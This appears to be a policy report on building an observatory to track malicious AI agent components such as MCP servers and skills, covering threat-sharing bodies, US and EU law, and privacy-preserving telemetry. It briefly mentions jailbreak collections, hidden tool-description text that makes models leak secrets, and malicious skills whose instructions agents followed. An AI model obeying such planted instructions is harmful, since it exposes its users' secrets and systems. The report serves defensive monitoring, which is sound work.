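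Pooling flags also combines the registries' mistakes. If each of the five registries wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, independently of the others, about 23% of harmless skills will have a flag from at least one registry. Members should therefore share confirmed cases, or the evidence behind a flag, rather than block every skill that any member has flagged.

The free-rider problem follows from the same arithmetic. A registry that receives the others' findings but keeps its own secret still protects its users 83% of the time. If it stops scanning, the other four registries' findings protect its users 76% of the time, and it saves the whole cost of scanning. Every registry has this incentive, but if all of them keep their findings secret, each protects its users only 30% of the time.

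### Members who must contribute

CTA deals with free riders by making contribution a condition of membership. Its bylaws require each member to submit a certain amount of data every week, which CTA scores. Jenkins, CTA's former chief analytic officer, explains in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it* that the scoring rewards speed and context, and that each contribution carries its submitter's name. Members also share research with each other 24 to 72 hours before publishing it, so that they can protect their customers before attackers learn of the discovery.

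Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023) put the flow of data at about 11 million technical observations a month. Daniel said CTA had never had to expel a member for failing to contribute.

The best example of a benefit is from 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware was spreading. Security firms assumed that it arrived by email, and each supposed that it had missed the message. When CTA's 14 members compared notes, none of them had seen one, so they looked for another route, which turned out to be a flaw in Windows. Daniel estimates that this saved 24 to 72 hours, and Palo Alto Networks, one of CTA's founders, puts it at 24 to 48 hours per member. Both sources have a stake in CTA, but the reasoning is convincing, because one firm could easily miss an email, and the fact that all 14 found none is good evidence that there wasn't one.

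The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) is free and has no minimum contribution. According to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The amount of data swung wildly:

| Year | Items shared through AIS |
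|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 10.3 million |

Much of the 2022 collapse happened because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, left. A security platform that joined in March 2024 accounted for 89% of that year's public collection. A regulator using this series to track cyberattacks would mostly have been measuring the effects of one organisation leaving and another joining.

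This comparison supports CTA's rule but doesn't prove that it works. CTA's members are security firms with plenty of data to share, while AIS also serves state and local governments, which may join mainly to receive warnings. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by the agency that runs AIS. The participants who replied to a request for feedback found the programme useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached replied.

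An observatory could adapt the rule for registries by requiring each member to share, at minimum, the hash and dates of every component it removes, however few. This would be fairer than a fixed weekly quota, which would shut out volunteer projects such as the official MCP Registry. The grading should reward findings that others confirm rather than volume, because otherwise a member could meet its obligation by forwarding thousands of raw scanner flags.

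Many industries also have their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and companies are still founding them. McCann (2026), in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, reports that eight large American communications companies set one up in May 2026. In CI-ISAC Australia's *CI-ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), members are told to share frankly and only for cyber security, which addresses the fear that a rival will use the information to win customers. But new centres and sensible rules are weak evidence that ISACs work. Better evidence would be data on how often their warnings reached members before an attack.

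### Reports that pilots can make safely

Aviation has dealt with embarrassment more directly. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because aviation workers were reluctant to report themselves to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before analysing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

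The system has received more than two million reports, so people clearly trust it. Those reports have led to warnings about confusing procedures and faulty equipment. They can't show how common a problem is, though, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

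A similar scheme for agents could collect near misses that would otherwise stay private, such as a host that almost shipped with a malicious connector or a registry that restored a harmful skill by mistake. But pilots have a strong reason to report because the FAA could otherwise punish them. A registry that leaves a malicious skill online usually faces no penalty, so a promise not to punish it gives it little reason to report. Protected reporting also does nothing about publishers who mean to cause harm.

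### What the labs have agreed to share

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have an information-sharing agreement, which they signed in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

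The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms. It mentions collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and resources for dealing with biological and cyber risks. It gives no figures for how much members shared or how often they acted on what was shared, so outsiders can't verify the improvements.

Little of the data in this field seems to fit the agreement. If an MCP server's tool description contained hidden text that made models leak secrets, a lab could probably share it as an attack on the model. A skill that installs an ordinary password stealer fits less clearly, and routine counts of tool calls appear to be outside the agreement. The registries and security firms that see most harmful components aren't members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier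 AI companies. Meanwhile, when members report an attack on a model that arrived through a public component, they could include the component's name and hash with little extra effort.

### The American centre that hasn't opened

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing AI security information. No such government centre appears to be operating yet. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also runs AIS, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not give a completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

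In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). By 30 November a presidential task force was still weighing how AI developers and infrastructure companies should share information about incidents (THE Journal, *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026). CISA already has relationships with the companies that run critical infrastructure, but it has been missing from public discussions of the task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

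The AI-ISAC shares its name with a different body, which a private organisation launched at the Kennedy Space Center in December 2023, according to EIN Presswire's *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches* (2023). The information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should build on existing centres. This makes sense for harmful components, since most of the attacks found so far used familiar malware and stolen passwords. An existing centre could start exchanging hashes of malicious skills now.

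### American legal protection, for now

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk of sharing. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. The Act also exempts the information from public-records requests and bars regulators from using it to punish the company that supplied it. In return, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

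The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. It is in force as of 5 December 2026, but the current extension runs only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Industry groups want the Act renewed until 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on the government's contacts with social media companies.

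The Act's protection depends on what information a company shares, so it can apply to any kind of component. The hash of a password-stealing skill would probably qualify, as would the web address that receives the passwords or a description of a security flaw in an MCP server. Monthly counts of harmless payment tools would not qualify. Sharing is voluntary, and small registries and unpaid publishers get the same protection as large companies because the Act covers private persons and organisations of any size.

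Legal protection alone hasn't been enough to make companies share. Participation in AIS fell by about two thirds between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was fully in force. After it expired, Daniel told Roll Call that he had seen little change among those already sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might discourage organisations from starting. An observatory could face the same reluctance, because it would be asking hosts and registries to start sharing.

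### European duties and who escapes them

European law makes some reporting compulsory. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and the disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 puts a similar duty on makers of the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, some of them to December 2027 or later, so a regulator should check the current dates before relying on Article 73.

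A calendar server or a skill is not normally an AI system itself, so its publisher has no duty under either article. The authorities would learn of an incident only through the provider of the agent or the model. Article 25 requires suppliers of tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will give the system's provider. It exempts tools that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so many components are not covered by this rule either.

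The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products containing software, comes closer. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This applies to companies that sell MCP servers for customers to install. It also applies to a remote server that is a necessary part of a product its maker sells, but mostly not to stand-alone online services. The Act defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only prose probably falls outside it, even if an agent could do serious damage by following it.

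A developer who publishes open-source software without making money from it isn't a manufacturer under the Act. Foundations that support such software for commercial use will have lighter duties from December 2027. According to the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market, which would exempt many registries.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain data, including non-public data, to study systemic risks. It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Apple's and Google's app stores qualify, but a registry with tens of thousands of skills is unlikely to have nearly that many users. Another part of the Act may be more useful. It requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to send their reasons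 for removing content to a public database. If a large lab's component directory counts as an online platform, its removals should appear there.

| Law | Skill | MCP server | Small registry | Unpaid open-source publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2015 (protects voluntary sharing) | Signs of an attack | Signs of an attack, security flaws | Protected if it shares | Protected if they share |
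| EU AI Act (incident reports) | Only through the agent or model | Only through the agent or model | No duty | No duty |
| Cyber Resilience Act (vulnerability reports) | Scripts perhaps, prose probably not | If sold for installation or part of a product | Usually no duty | No duty |
| Digital Services Act (researchers' access) | If on a very large platform | If on a very large platform | No duty | No duty |

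Quite possibly, none of these laws required anyone to report the Paperclip campaign of July 2026, a family of malicious skills with more than 1.7 million recorded installs. Skills.sh only listed the files, and the real Paperclip had no flaw for its makers to report. The agents followed instructions that their users had installed, so host makers could argue that nobody had exploited a vulnerability in their products. A lab might have had to report the campaign if it had learned of serious harm, but the number of victims is unknown.

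### Asking or requiring

Voluntary sharing is quick and can include things that no law would define well, such as a suspicion, a near miss or an unfinished analysis. It can also cross borders and include hobbyists whom the European laws exempt. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Its members would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the concern is reasonable. A regulator can address it by tying the duty to the incident, so that a company has the same obligation whether or not it has told its peers.

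Compulsory reporting covers companies that have something to hide, which are the least likely to report voluntarily. It also produces comparable figures, which AIS could not do when its largest contributors joined and left. If every registry has to publish its slowest removals, no registry looks bad just for disclosing them.

The danger is asking for too much. If ClawHub had been required to report every skill a scanner flagged, it would have sent more than 24,000 reports for June alone, most of them probably about harmless skills. The Forum also cautions against deadlines that leave no time for analysis, because they produce unreliable reports.

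A narrow duty on the large hosts and registries would avoid most of this. Each time one of them removed or blocked a component for being malicious, it would report the component's hash, the dates of listing, first warning and removal, and the number of installs. The company already has these facts, and reporting them requires little judgement. Hosts would also have to tell an observatory, on request, how many machines had loaded a component with a particular hash. Companies could share anything less certain through a voluntary scheme with CTA's rules on contribution.

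Such a duty would also let the regulator encourage reporting by waiving the penalty for a registry that promptly reported its own late removal, as the FAA does for pilots who report their own violations.

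## Collecting usage data within privacy limits

A host that counts tool calls for an observatory has to take the counts from records that can also contain private information. When an agent moves a user's meeting with Ana, the arguments of the call may include Ana's name and the new day. If Ana is an oncologist, anyone who reads the record could infer that the user may have cancer. A search tool receives the user's query, an email tool receives the whole message, and a law firm's filing tool may receive clients' names.

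OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the arguments and results of tool calls as possibly sensitive, and software that follows it records them only if someone opts in. Addresses can also reveal sensitive information. For example, OpenTelemetry's sample values for MCP include the location of a customer database and the path to a report in a user's documents folder.

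### From public listings to full call records

A list of the components a firm uses can identify it, even if the dataset omits the firm's name and the arguments passed to each component. Suppose a firm uses three components, each used by one organisation in 100. If organisations chose components independently, only one in a million would use all three. Real choices are related, so the true figure is higher, but someone who learned of the three from a job advertisement might still find the firm in the dataset. They could then see its other components, which might include a server with a known security flaw.

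| Data | What it could reveal | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Public listings and code | Publishers' contact details, passwords left in by mistake | Anyone, without those details |
| Totals for a component across many organisations | Little, unless the group is small | Observatory |
| Components on one machine or in one organisation | The organisation's identity and weaknesses | Host or employer |
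| Names and times of one person's tool calls | Working hours, habits, perhaps an illness | Host or employer, for a limited time |
| Arguments and results | Messages, queries, client and health data | Only those who need them to carry out the call |

Publicly available data can include private information. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's programming interface returned the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, although ClawHub's website didn't show these addresses and GitHub hides them by default. An observatory that saved every response in full would have accidentally collected private email addresses. It should delete such fields on arrival and keep the account number, which is enough to recognise a publisher.

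Certificate logs have a similar problem. If a company gets a public certificate for "payroll-mcp.example.com", that name becomes public, even if the server is only for its own staff. An attacker can then search for it just as Padilla did. An observatory can count these servers without publishing a list of them.

### Collecting less

According to Anthropic's documentation, an employer can set Claude Code to send a record of each tool call to a server it chooses. By default, these records omit the arguments and replace the name of any tool from a user-added MCP server with "mcp_tool" and the name of any outside plugin with "third-party". This protects users, but it also prevents anyone from using the records to count individual components.

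One setting restores the names, but it also adds commands, file paths and web addresses. The employer can filter these out afterwards, but it would be safer if hosts offered an intermediate setting that recorded a public component's identifier and hash but no arguments.

Replacing component names with hashes provides little protection by itself. Anyone can hash the names of all public components and look for matches, and a private component with an obvious name is easy to guess. Claude Code leaves the hash of a company's settings out of its default records because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

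Without a tool call's arguments, an observatory can't tell whether an agent paid £5 or £5 million. A host could record the amount in broad bands, such as "under £100", if a financial supervisor needed to know. That requires deciding what to ask before collecting the data.

### Leaving out small groups

The simplest way to protect privacy in published totals is to set a minimum group size. An observatory might report a component only if at least 50 organisations use it. The observatory has to count organisations rather than machines, since one firm could own 50 machines.

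Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. If an observatory publishes a European total and all but one of the national totals, readers can calculate the missing one, so it has to withhold a second country's total as well.

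A minimum of 50 also hides every attack with fewer than 50 victims, along with most new components in their first weeks.

### Adding up answers that nobody sees

Minimum group sizes protect what an observatory publishes, but the observatory still holds the individual answers. With secure aggregation, it never receives them. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by splitting the data between two servers, which different organisations should run. The protocol was still an IETF draft in October 2026, but *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) describes Divvi Up, a working telemetry service that splits data this way.

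One of the methods it can use is Prio, which splits each answer into two random-looking numbers. Suppose that three hosts report whether they have a certain skill, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that all sums keep only their last two digits:

| | True answer | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Host 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Host 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Sum | 2 | 24 | 78 |

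The two sums add up to 102, and the last two digits, 02, show that two hosts have the skill. Server A can't tell from the number 37 whether host 1 answered yes or no. The real protocol uses much larger numbers, and the hosts also send a proof that each answer is either 0 or 1. The servers can therefore reject an answer of 1,000, but they can't detect a host that falsely answers 1. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) sets out the cryptography behind this protocol.

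Privacy depends on at least one of the two server operators being honest, because they can read every answer if they combine their numbers. Geoghegan and colleagues therefore warn against storing both sets of numbers with the same cloud company. An operator could also group one real host with many fake ones whose answers it knows, then subtract those answers from the total to learn the real host's answer. Requiring hosts to prove their identity and adding noise both make this harder.

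Secure aggregation makes attacks harder to investigate. Each report normally counts towards one total and can't be used again. An observatory that kept only totals could not search old records, as antivirus companies do, for a component it hadn't thought to count.

### How much noise hides one organisation

An exact total can still reveal one organisation's data. If a count rises from 61 to 62 on the day a bank joins, anyone who knows the date learns that the bank has the component. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count. Its privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one organisation's data can affect the result. Any published figure is at most e^ε times as likely with that organisation's data as without it, and vice versa. With ε = 0.5, someone who was 50% sure that the bank had taken part could become at most 62% sure.

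A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is:

√2 × (number of components one organisation can report) ÷ ε

If each organisation reports one component, this is √2 × 1 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8. If each can report up to 50, it is √2 × 50 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 141, because one organisation can affect 50 counts.

Someone has to hold the true counts before adding this noise. With randomised response, each host adds its own. At ε = 1, it gives the true answer 73.1% of the time and the opposite answer 26.9% of the time. The observatory knows these rates and can correct for them, but the random answers leave an error. For 10,000 hosts, its standard deviation is about:

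√(10,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) ÷ (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 96

| Method | ε | Standard deviation | 95% of errors are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, one component per organisation | 0.5 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Laplace noise, up to 50 components | 0.5 | 141 | 300 |
| Randomised response, one component, 10,000 hosts | 1 | 96 | 188 |

The last row has weaker privacy than the others. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation for randomised response would be about 198. Secure aggregation avoids much of this error without requiring anyone to hold the true counts. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest having both servers add noise independently, so that one dishonest operator can't remove all of it. If each server added the full amount of noise, the standard deviation would rise from 141 to 200.

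Common components are easy to count despite the noise. If 4,000 organisations use a browser server, the second method would usually give a figure between 3,700 and 4,300. That is accurate enough to show that the server is popular, but a rise of 200 in a month could easily be noise.

With a standard deviation of 141, the observatory could not distinguish an attack on three organisations from no attack. Under randomised response, it would expect about 2,689 "yes" answers if nobody had the malicious skill and 2,691 if three hosts did. Even the smallest noise in the table is too large, because it would turn a true count of zero into three or more about 11% of the time. Across the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June, that could mean about 7,000 false alarms.

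Repeated reports make the problem worse for an observatory that wants to follow components for years. Under the simplest accounting rule, twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 6 for the year. Someone who was 50% sure that a bank had taken part could become 99.8% sure. Keeping the whole year within ε = 0.5 would raise the standard deviation for 50 components from 141 to about 1,700. More careful accounting can reduce this, but an observatory would do better to publish quarterly or ask about fewer components. If it asked only about five named payment servers, the standard deviation for a single report at ε = 0.5 would be 14.

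### Summaries written by a model

Counts don't show what people were trying to do. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system for finding this out, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on, and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar answers, drops small groups, and has a model write a short description of each remaining group. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

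In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations it studied, a pattern that download counts cannot show.

But nobody can read the underlying conversations to check such a result, and if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even if there isn't one. The pilot also left out Anthropic's business customers and developers who use its models directly, so it provides no evidence about, for example, how a bank's agents use payment tools.

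Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the pilot's results for two weeks. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to make such links less likely by raising the minimum group size and changing how the model writes descriptions. This is a reasonable way to protect users, but an observatory of components needs tool names. It would do better to count public components separately than to rely on clues in the summaries.

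The summaries may also be less safe than this audit suggests. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the system that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of invented test conversations. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it doesn't publish a study's dates until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details earlier. Without a formal guarantee, the safety of the summaries depends on how difficult such attacks are in practice. *Urania* (2025) proposes a version with differential privacy, though the original Clio paper said this would be difficult for such detailed text.

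### A separate channel for incidents

The privacy protections for routine statistics are designed to hide rare events, so an observatory needs another way to find victims when there are as few as three, without weakening the protections for everyone else. Asking hosts to search their records for a malicious component's hash would be enough, if the request included good evidence and hosts limited what they disclosed. Each host would warn affected customers directly and give the observatory only the dates and the number of organisations affected, with no statistical noise added. The host would share a victim's name or call records only with the victim's permission or under a legal order.

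Hosts also have to decide how long to keep those records. Zero-day attacks can stay hidden for most of a year, so a host that deleted everything after 90 days would often lose the records of an attack's beginning. A host could instead delete arguments within days but keep hashes and dates for two years. The hashes and dates would still need strict protection because they amount to a list of each user's components.

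### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It covers a record of an employee's tool calls but may not cover a company's list of components. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for using personal data. A private observatory could argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on users. A public authority can't rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks and would normally need a law that gives it the task. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for health data. Tool-call arguments may contain such data, which is another reason not to collect them.

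Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose can't use it for an incompatible one. The GDPR makes an exception for statistics and research with suitable safeguards, so a host might be able to turn its operating records into counts for an observatory. A government couldn't use the same exception to investigate a particular user through those records. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted guidelines on scientific research in 2026 and opened them for consultation.

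Anonymous data is exempt from the GDPR. The EDPB's draft guidelines (July 2026) propose three tests for anonymity: nobody can single out one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something specific about them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the last test also applies to totals if they reveal something about an unusual person. According to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), data that fails a test may still be found anonymous after further analysis, and whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. A list of installations with numbers in place of account names might be personal data for a host that can look up the accounts, but anonymous for an observatory that can't.

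Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies even before any data leaves the device. It requires consent for reading information from a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. A host can therefore read a skill folder without consent to load the skill, but reading it to send statistics to an observatory probably requires consent, even if the host adds noise to the statistics before sending them.

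The European Commission has proposed moving part of this rule into the GDPR where the information is personal data, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The proposal was still before the Council of the EU in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Anyone planning to collect data from devices should check its current status.

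Usage data from employers needs particular care. Claude Code's records can include an employee's email address, and Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that an employer can also choose to receive the full text of what staff ask Cowork, Anthropic's office agent. Consent is a weak basis for collecting this data because employees may feel unable to refuse. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set their own rules for data about employees, and in Germany a works council has a say over systems that can monitor staff. An observatory can avoid many of these problems by accepting only totals for a whole organisation, so it never receives data about individual employees.

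### If a government runs the feed

The most serious objection to collecting usage data is that a government's feed of agent activity would become a surveillance system. Agents increasingly read people's messages, make their appointments and spend their money. A database that officials built to count payment tools could also show who had contacted a lawyer or looked for an abortion clinic. A promise to use the data only for safety is weak protection, because a later government can change the rules.

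The objection is convincing against any central store of call records, and an observatory shouldn't build one. It is much weaker against totals from secure aggregation. If an independent organisation runs one of the two servers, the government can't read individual answers without that organisation's help. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that a host could show users what it would count and who runs the servers, and ask for consent before sending anything.

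A government might still force both operators to cooperate, so at least one should be outside its jurisdiction. The incident channel is harder to defend, because a government could send the hash of a skill that helps people avoid censorship and ask how many organisations have it. Hosts should answer only when they have seen evidence that the component is malicious, and should refuse to give users' names without a legal order. The observatory could record every request in a public transparency log, with a short delay if immediate publication would warn an attacker. Outsiders could then see if requests began to go beyond malicious components.

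## Who should run the observatory

Whoever runs an observatory will ask companies for sensitive records, then publish findings that may cost some of them customers. A government or funder choosing an operator should ask six questions about each candidate:

- Can it get records of use and harm, as well as public listings?
- Is it independent of the companies it would measure?
- Does it have legal power to demand records and keep them confidential?
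- Will it still be collecting the same data in ten years?
- Does it have the technical skill to examine components?
- Will companies and governments in other countries trust it?

No candidate does well on all six. The companies with the best data are the ones an observatory would measure, and a government that can compel firms at home may get less help from firms abroad.

### Companies that already hold the data

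A registry or host could start immediately, because it already has publishers' account details, removal dates and some usage data. But it would be reporting on its own failures, and it sees only its own part of the ecosystem. It can also cut off access, as ClawHub did with its public files while Xiong and Zhang were studying them. A lab that ran the observatory would also see its rivals' usage counts.

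The official MCP registry has less to gain commercially, but a very small group runs it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, the group had four members in April 2026 and met for 30 minutes a week. One of its two leads works for PulseMCP, which has its own directory of servers, and the other works for Stacklok, which sells software for managing them. The charter also excludes ranking servers for users. The group could supply good data to an observatory, but it couldn't run one.

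The Agentic AI Foundation, which has looked after MCP since December 2025, has more resources. In October 2026 it also took on the Agent Skills format, so it could get registries and hosts to record components in the same way. It had 305 members by then, and one of its working groups deals with tracing and auditing what agents do (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The foundation's main weakness is its funding. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight companies had each paid $350,000 for influence over its strategy, budget and choice of projects. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make hosts. Their combined $2.8 million could pay for a small observatory, but the companies it monitored would then control its budget. When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the maintainers would keep their existing way of making decisions. That gives the protocol some protection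 from the paying members, but an observatory would need a similar guarantee.

Security firms have the strongest technical record. Koi found the ClawHavoc campaign, Zenity Labs found the Paperclip campaign, and Unit 42 found the harmful skills that ClawHub's checks had missed. These firms also sell protection against what they find. For example, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, September 2026) reported that Ox Security, which sells software for finding security shortcomings, had found them in an analysis of more than 15,000 MCP servers.

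A firm with this conflict of interest can get a high or low number without inventing anything, simply by choosing its definition. On Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that one firm's scanner flagged 3.8% of the skills it had checked and another's flagged 13.8%. Both figures were accurate counts of flags. An observatory should welcome security firms' discoveries, but someone who doesn't sell scanners should decide what counts as harmful and estimate how common it is.

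### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already built a working monitor, and its partnership with the Bank of England gave the work a clear purpose. A public body also has no commercial interest in selling scanners. Governments can give such a body legal power to collect confidential records, although AISI has relied mainly on cooperation.

The institute has been less open with its data. Stein offers the list of 177,436 tools only "upon request". A public download would let anyone find out why some figures in the paper differ from those in AISI's summary.

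ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives the vulnerability reports that the Cyber Resilience Act requires from manufacturers. No private operator could demand these reports, but ENISA can't learn from them how many people use a component.

The US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has technical staff and working relationships with the labs, but a government can quickly change an institute's purpose. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and a new administration renamed it and changed its priorities in 2025. An observatory that has to follow components for ten years would probably outlast several governments.

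### The CVE programme's funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that manufacturers, security firms and regulators can refer to the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for the programme would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

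The extension lasted 11 months. Members of the programme's board announced a separate CVE Foundation and said they were worried about a worldwide resource "being tied to a single government sponsor" (Krebs on Security, 2025).

The CVE programme's funding now looks much safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, the programme used to compete for leftover money and now has a protected place in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it. One person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The 24-member board mainly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

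Congress has considered giving the CVE programme a firmer legal basis. CISA is allowed to run it, but no law specifically requires it to, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) describes a proposal to give CISA this duty and create a 15-member board to set policy, with some seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. The security company runZero reports that the House Rules Committee cleared a CVE amendment for debate on 29 June 2026. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

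That warning applies to agent components too, because MCP changed so much in July 2026 that the usual test for finding servers stopped working on some of them. A law for an observatory should therefore set its duties and secure its budget but let the operator choose its methods.

Secure funding doesn't guarantee good data either. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts doubted the plan, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. An observatory should publish its error rates and coverage, starting in its first year.

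### Universities, non-profits and consortia

Universities produced many of the studies that an observatory would build on. They can publish embarrassing results and explain their methods in full, but they are worse at keeping a project going, because grants end and the students who maintain the crawlers graduate. Holzbauer and colleagues wanted to compare their results with earlier work, but could not find the labelled skill datasets that several studies had promised. A university would be better at checking an observatory's results than at running it for a decade.

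A membership consortium, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, can require each member to contribute data, which no university can do. Members would probably trust it with more data than they would give a government. But they would decide what to publish, and a registry might join mainly to keep its slow removals out of the results. Non-members, including most publishers, would have little say.

The best existing model is the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that for more than 20 years has scanned the internet for vulnerable and infected machines and warned their owners free of charge. Its *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025) says the foundation serves 201 national cybersecurity response teams in 175 countries and more than 9,000 other organisations. No other candidate has comparable evidence that it is trusted across borders.

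Less than 1% of those 9,000 organisations gave Shadowserver any financial support, while its costs were $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year. If about 90 of them covered the whole cost, each would pay about $53,000 a year. Shadowserver also relies on grants and funded projects. It depended on a small group of sponsors until 2020, then created an alliance of paying partners to spread the cost.

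Partners also get votes on what Shadowserver scans, although urgent work can take priority. Shadowserver Foundation's *The Shadowserver Alliance* (2026) lists one vote for partners that pay at least $10,000 and ten for those that pay at least $250,000. This favours small partners, since 25 of them paying $10,000 each would have 25 votes for the same $250,000. Even a few votes could be a problem for an observatory, because a lab might vote to examine a rival's directory more often than its own. Funders could vote on extra studies, but they should have no say in the regular counts, the definition of harm or which registries to cover.

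### What it would cost

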